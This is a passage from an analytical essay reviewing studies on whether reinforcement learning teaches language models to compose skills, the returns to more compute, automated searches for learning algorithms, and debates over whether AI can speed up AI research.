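In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled what the model knew before reinforcement learning began. They taught it invented functions, with uninformative names such as func_16, that each change a string of letters. The model then had to predict the result of applying one function to the output of another, without seeing their definitions. It had already learned the functions, so not knowing them couldn't explain a failure. It also couldn't have learned to solve these problems from its pretraining data, because the functions were invented.

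Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training included pairs of functions, the model learned to handle new pairs and chains longer than any in its training. Further training by next-token prediction on the model's own correct answers did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

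According to a summary on a personal blog, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), the base model caught up with the trained one on single functions as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On chains of three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead. Yuan and colleagues think earlier studies found no new abilities because they tested tasks the base model could already do fairly well.

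In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled the whole of pretraining. They trained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of solutions to Countdown. Trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised with, and handled arrangements they had never seen. They mastered expressions that split the work evenly, such as $(a+b)\times(c+d)$, before lopsided ones such as $a-(b\times(c+d))$.

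Other results are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practice on isolated skills may not be enough, and that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills too.

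The sharpest disagreement is with *Select and Improve* (2026), where the model had to chain several calculations in a finite number system. When its earlier training included worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part on its own. The paper describes this result as "in tension with" the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

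The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues included chains of only two functions, which a model that knows both functions will sometimes get right by itself. *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning on problems with at least three parts, which the model may have solved too rarely by itself to learn from. Repeating the second experiment with two-part problems in the reinforcement learning stage could test this.

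The studies of 2026 have made the extreme positions harder to defend but have not settled the dispute, which *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still describes as open. Reinforcement learning can combine known skills in ways that the base model almost never would, which is more than selection in any useful sense. It does so when some of the combinations already earn rewards. None of these experiments shows it creating a skill from nothing, and the skills they study are small and well defined. Reinforcement learning could produce a component such as forming new concepts if that component consists of abilities that pretraining has already supplied, but nobody knows whether it does.

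### Supplying easier steps

Developers can try to make the first successes less rare by rewarding partial solutions, as Avida does by rewarding simpler functions. But these rewards can also lead to a dead end. In Manufactoria, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is correct, but improving it further may mean starting again. In DELTA, the partial reward helped training get started, but the partial reward alone became useless after about 100 updates.

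Programs come with tests that easily provide partial credit. Checking the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument takes more work, and for an ability that nobody can describe, it is unclear what would count as a step. Where feedback on steps is possible, it can enormously reduce the compute needed, just as a circuit takes far less compute to find when each of its parts is useful on its own. Foster and colleagues prove, under additional assumptions, that exploring step by step can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens.

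Training on easier problems first can work too, but they have to be the right ones. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate families of Manufactoria problems that were about equally hard. After practising on problems where the factory had to recognise patterns of colours, the model nearly mastered the target problems. Practising on problems where the factory had to treat the colours as binary digits and compare numbers didn't help. Easy-to-hard training is therefore difficult in practice when a developer doesn't know what a missing component consists of, because they can't easily tell which problems will lead to it.

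Worked examples can replace a long search. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up with examples of composed functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much total training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies problems at the edge of a model's ability and uses a teacher to guide the model through them. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256, so the declines Yue and colleagues measured are avoidable. But the new reasoning came partly from the teacher, and a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

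A system can also generate its own practice problems. This is easiest when joining two problems produces a new one whose answer a program can check, as with string functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to existing problems with verifiable answers. The generator could keep problems at a difficulty where the model succeeds about half the time, so that almost every group of attempts contains both successes and failures. But joining known problems only gives the model practice in combining known skills. To teach an ability the model doesn't have yet, the generator would need to invent problems that reward it, and to judge the answers correctly.

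### Returns to more compute

Most of these experiments used models with up to 32 billion parameters and a few hundred to a few thousand updates, far less than leading companies use. Some may have failed only because training stopped too early. If Sun and colleagues had stopped after 400 updates with the strict reward, they would have reported that the model couldn't learn the task. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 updates after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

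OpenAI's training curves for its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, give a rough idea of returns at a larger scale. On AIME problems, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. A later chart covering both models shows scores rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increased about 10,000-fold. Letting a trained model think for longer, with 100 times as much compute per answer, raised scores more, from about 20% to 80%. At the rate in the o1 chart, the same gain would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. These figures are approximate because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts. They are also average scores on one competition, which can rise whether training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

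Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to total training compute because companies started from a small base. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds about 9% to the total. Once the two stages use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model had used equal amounts for the two stages.

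The feedback also carries little information, since a right-or-wrong check conveys at most one bit about a whole attempt. When the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the average is about 0.0015 bits per check, because the result is almost always a predictable failure.

For problems without partial credit, ten times as many attempts will find successes that are ten times rarer. Even a large increase in compute therefore lets training find solutions with only a few more unlikely steps, as with circuits that do nothing until they are complete. Larger gains have to come from making the steps more likely, through better pretraining, practice on related problems, or possibly models that improve their own training.

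## Systems that search for better learning methods

A model that could improve training methods might not need every component of cognition from the start. It could run experiments until it found a way to train the missing components into itself or a successor. This second half of the argument for scaling needs a much weaker assumption than the first, only that scaling can produce a competent AI researcher.

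Suppose language models cannot keep learning over months of work. According to the argument, further training will still make them good at programming and running experiments. They will identify their failures on long projects, create data or rewards that exercise the missing ability, try many training methods on small models, and apply the best one to a large model. In the meantime, they can use a clumsy substitute, such as a separate round of reinforcement learning for every new subject. The improved model then works on the next missing ability.

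This could fail in several ways. The research may require the missing ability, in which case it could not start. Half the component may score no better than none of it on any test, so every experiment looks like a failure. The model may try only familiar kinds of change when the right one is unfamiliar. A method that works in small models may fail in large ones, and few companies can afford many large runs. Closing one gap may not help much with the next.

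Researchers tested part of the argument before language models could do research, by having computers search for learning algorithms directly.

### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve machine learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions, and one that ran after the program saw the right answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations at about high-school level, such as multiplying two numbers or taking a sine. The researchers left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

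The main experiments started with empty programs. In each cycle, the search picked ten programs at random from a population, copied the best one and usually mutated the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program. A mutation could add or remove an instruction, change one detail of an instruction, or scramble a whole part of the program.

Good programs were extremely rare. Even when the researchers allowed only the operations needed for linear regression and fixed the programs at the right length, only about one random program in ten million did better than a hand-written one. On another task that they still call trivial, the figure could be one in a trillion. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

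The number of tasks affected what evolution found. In one experiment, a small neural network with random weights supplied the right answers. When the search used a single network, the evolved program copied that network's formula and stored its weights as constants. With many networks that had different weights, stored constants no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by gradient descent. This program included backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a network with several layers. But here too the researchers had allowed only the operations that such a network needs, which made backpropagation much easier to find. The transformers trained on regression likewise needed many tasks before they learned a general procedure.

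Real and colleagues then allowed a much wider set of operations and used small image-recognition tasks. The search ran on 10,000 processor cores for about five days. At the speeds they report, it went through between 9 and 43 trillion programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a simple two-layer network. The best program classified 84.1% of new images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the network. In that program, the search had rediscovered two useful techniques, one that gives every update the same length and one equivalent to averaging the weights from different points in training.

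Evolution also adapted its algorithms to the training conditions. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise, which helps to prevent overfitting. None of 30 runs with 800 examples did. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a step size that shrank during training, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer.

Everything notable in these programs was already known, and the design of the search kept it from finding some known methods. The programs handled one example at a time, so they couldn't use techniques that compare the examples in a batch. They also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deeper network separately.

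### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was harder to improve on. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic ideas such as value functions, which estimate future reward. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported that searches with minimal built-in structure had still not outperformed hand-designed algorithms.

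In a *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described a search that found a learning rule that outperformed many designed by people. They replaced the equations that tell an agent how to learn with a neural network, called the meta-network. Each agent chose actions and also made extra predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning. The meta-network used the agent's outputs and rewards to determine how the agent should change.

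The meta-network started with random weights, so its instructions were useless at first. A large population of agents learned from it, each in its own environment. While the agents learned, the researchers used gradient descent to improve the meta-network's learning rule. They calculated how a small change to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusted it in the direction that helped.

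The search produced one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. Disco57 could train agents, without further adjustment, in two collections of environments that the search had not used. Adding those collections to the search produced a second rule, Disco103. The researchers tested both rules on other unfamiliar games, including NetHack (a complicated dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). The rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in the search. The extra predictions had come to represent things such as whether a large reward was coming or how undecided the agent would soon be.

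The discovered learning rules improved as the search used more experience and more varied environments. So a search with more compute can find better learning methods as well as better weights, at least within a search space that researchers have defined.

In a commentary on the result, the computer scientist Joel Lehman (2025) thinks defining this space was the main conceptual advance. He explains that the space had to be broad enough to contain new algorithms but smooth enough for small improvements to lead to them. The search therefore could not reach radically different conceptions of reinforcement learning. Adding those would take new human insights. The search also took the rewards as given, although choosing good rewards for complicated real-world tasks is one of the field's hardest problems.

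### How much of the design comes from the search

Steven Byrnes had made a similar objection to earlier work. A critic had pointed out that a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues found temporal-difference learning, a standard method. Byrnes replied that he would have to write thousands of lines of code, based on what people already knew about reinforcement learning, before he could run the best algorithm from that search. The search supplied only the loss function, which he estimated contained at most 104 bits of information. He was also not surprised that it found temporal-difference learning, because the researchers had made sure their search space included it.

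With 104 bits, a search can pick out one formula from about 2 × 10³¹. A short formula is a small part of a complete system, but it can matter a great deal. *AutoML-Zero* rediscovered backpropagation in a program of 14 instructions. Choosing each instruction from 65 operations takes about 6 bits, or about 84 bits in all, and specifying the memory addresses and constants takes more.

If Byrnes is right that learning algorithms rest on simple principles, the missing piece could be short enough for a search to find once people have built the rest. He has written that AGI might be only a few more such searches away, although he doubts it.

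His stronger argument is about time. A child takes years to develop a common-sense understanding of the world, and Byrnes expects an early AGI algorithm to need at least weeks or months before anyone could tell how well it worked. A search would then get very few results. Suppose that a company tests 100 versions of an algorithm every month for two years and always keeps the best. Picking one version out of 100 supplies at most 6.6 bits, so the whole search supplies at most

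$$24 \times \log_2 100 \approx 160 \text{ bits}$$

That might fill a gap in a human design, but it is far too little to produce a complicated design from scratch.

The search by Oh and colleagues weakens part of this case. Byrnes said that attempts to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had not produced state-of-the-art results, and the discovered rules come much closer to a counterexample. His estimate of 104 bits doesn't apply to them either, because the meta-network is much more than a short formula and the search got feedback on all of its weights at once. But the search could get that feedback only because agents show progress in a video game fairly quickly. A search for a component whose effects take months to appear would still be slow.

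Byrnes also expects a learning algorithm encoded in a network's weights to run inefficiently, perhaps by orders of magnitude. If the algorithm needs to sort a list, for example, the network has to imitate this with operations poorly suited to sorting. A system that writes its discoveries as computer code avoids this problem.

### Language models as AI researchers

Language models can write such code and have been trained on the research literature. A change that random mutation would produce once in a trillion programs might be among the first hundred that a language model generates, if published papers describe something similar. This training helps much less with an idea unlike anything in the papers. The model might generate it less often than random mutation would, just as reinforcement learning has difficulty finding answers that the base model almost never gives.

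Some researchers already combine language models with evolutionary search. The model rewrites the code of a learning rule, and the search keeps the versions that train agents best. But people still choose the agent's architecture and the other training settings beforehand.

Lehman suggests that language models could explore possible algorithms more like a community of human researchers does. He thinks the search by Oh and colleagues, which moved through a single series of small improvements, is unlikely to lead to endless innovation. When he wrote in 2025, the consensus seemed to favour language models, but he found it hard to predict which approach would succeed.

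### Rare ideas and repeated attempts

In their 2025 dialogue, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski disagree about how much AI can help with research. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up research towards AGI, but thinks a speedup of much more than twofold is unlikely. He thinks the missing ideas are the sort that most people never have, and that even a lucky researcher has only once. He argues that they require deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle, so ten times as much free time doesn't produce them ten times as fast. As far as he knows, the leading AI companies aren't working on these ideas, and if so, making those companies faster changes little.

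He compares forecasting from current progress to watching the number of horses pulling a carriage double repeatedly, from one to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented other ways to move them.

Demski expects more from ordinary research. A participant in an earlier debate had compared the discussion to whack-a-mole, because one person kept naming shortcomings of language models and the other kept proposing fixes. The participant thought there would always be another shortcoming nobody had mentioned. Demski replied that this is a serious problem for AI safety, where the first failure with a superintelligent system could be fatal, but that people trying to make AI more capable are playing "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". The models also don't need to overcome every shortcoming before they can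 help fix the rest.

He also questions whether progress depends on rare ideas. Programmers can often make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster through a series of modest improvements, and AI researchers can quickly test whether an idea works. In his view, they have long had more ideas than they could implement. A professor's plan for a complete cognitive system might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. Even an AI with no originality might therefore greatly speed up research if it could find everything people have written about intelligence and easily turn combinations of the ideas it found into working code.

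Retrying helps only if the attempts have a reasonable chance of working. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing a gap, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63%. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, the same increase raises it from only 0.01% to 0.1%. More attempts don't help at all if none of the methods researchers are trying can close the gap.

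Researchers can also learn from each failure what went wrong, and then they need far fewer attempts than if they guessed blindly. Demski's point about quick feedback is strongest in such cases. It is weaker for ideas that show no benefit until someone has worked them out almost completely, which seem to be the kind Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

By the end of the dialogue, Demski was less confident that automated research would take off before 2030. He had counted two major changes of method since 2022, first the training that turned language models into chatbots and then reinforcement learning for reasoning. At that rate, people would make only one or two more before AI became a major help with research. Those would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to succeed before companies could no longer afford it, around 2028.

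He expected training compute to grow 568-fold by July 2030, but he gave superintelligence at most a 10% chance by then if nothing else changed. Most of his remaining 30% for an intelligence explosion before 2030 therefore seems to depend on new methods.

### Building a component without having it

A search can build a component that it lacks itself. Evolution produced planning without being able to plan, and the mutations in *AutoML-Zero* did not depend on any knowledge of gradients. Both searches needed variants that differed in performance and a process that favoured the better ones. An AI researcher that lacks a component could likewise use a test to select better variants, even if it could not pass the test itself.

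People can write such tests for abilities that they have and can recognise. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests exploration in unfamiliar games, and scores on it rose quickly after its release. The creative thinking that Benson-Tilsen considers missing is harder to test. He argues that benchmarks are poor measures of general intelligence because they generally consist of short, similar tasks with clear criteria for success. A model might instead detect that its research projects keep failing, but each project would take a long time, and a failure would not reveal which component was missing.

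Another difficulty is that researchers run many small training runs and only a few large ones, so, as Benson-Tilsen points out, they mostly learn about problems visible in the small runs. If a component appears only above a certain scale, a change that would produce it may look useless in every experiment a company can afford to repeat. Results from small tests do sometimes hold at larger sizes. The best program in *AutoML-Zero* evolved on shrunken images and still worked on full-size ones, but its advantage was already visible on the small images.

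The hardest case is a part of cognition that research itself requires. Demski concedes that if current models have no creativity at all, a wave of AI-driven innovation may not be coming, depending on how one defines creativity. He thinks they have a little, and that a model with a little could help build one with more. Benson-Tilsen wants to see the evidence for this. They disagree partly about whether creativity comes in degrees, in which case a weak form could lead to a stronger one.

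If it doesn't, an AI model that does research might still have an advantage over gradient descent, because a researcher who understands how several parts work together can assemble them even when each is useless alone. For an ability that no textbook explains, such as forming new concepts, the model would have to work out by itself how the parts fit together, and this may require the ability it is trying to build.
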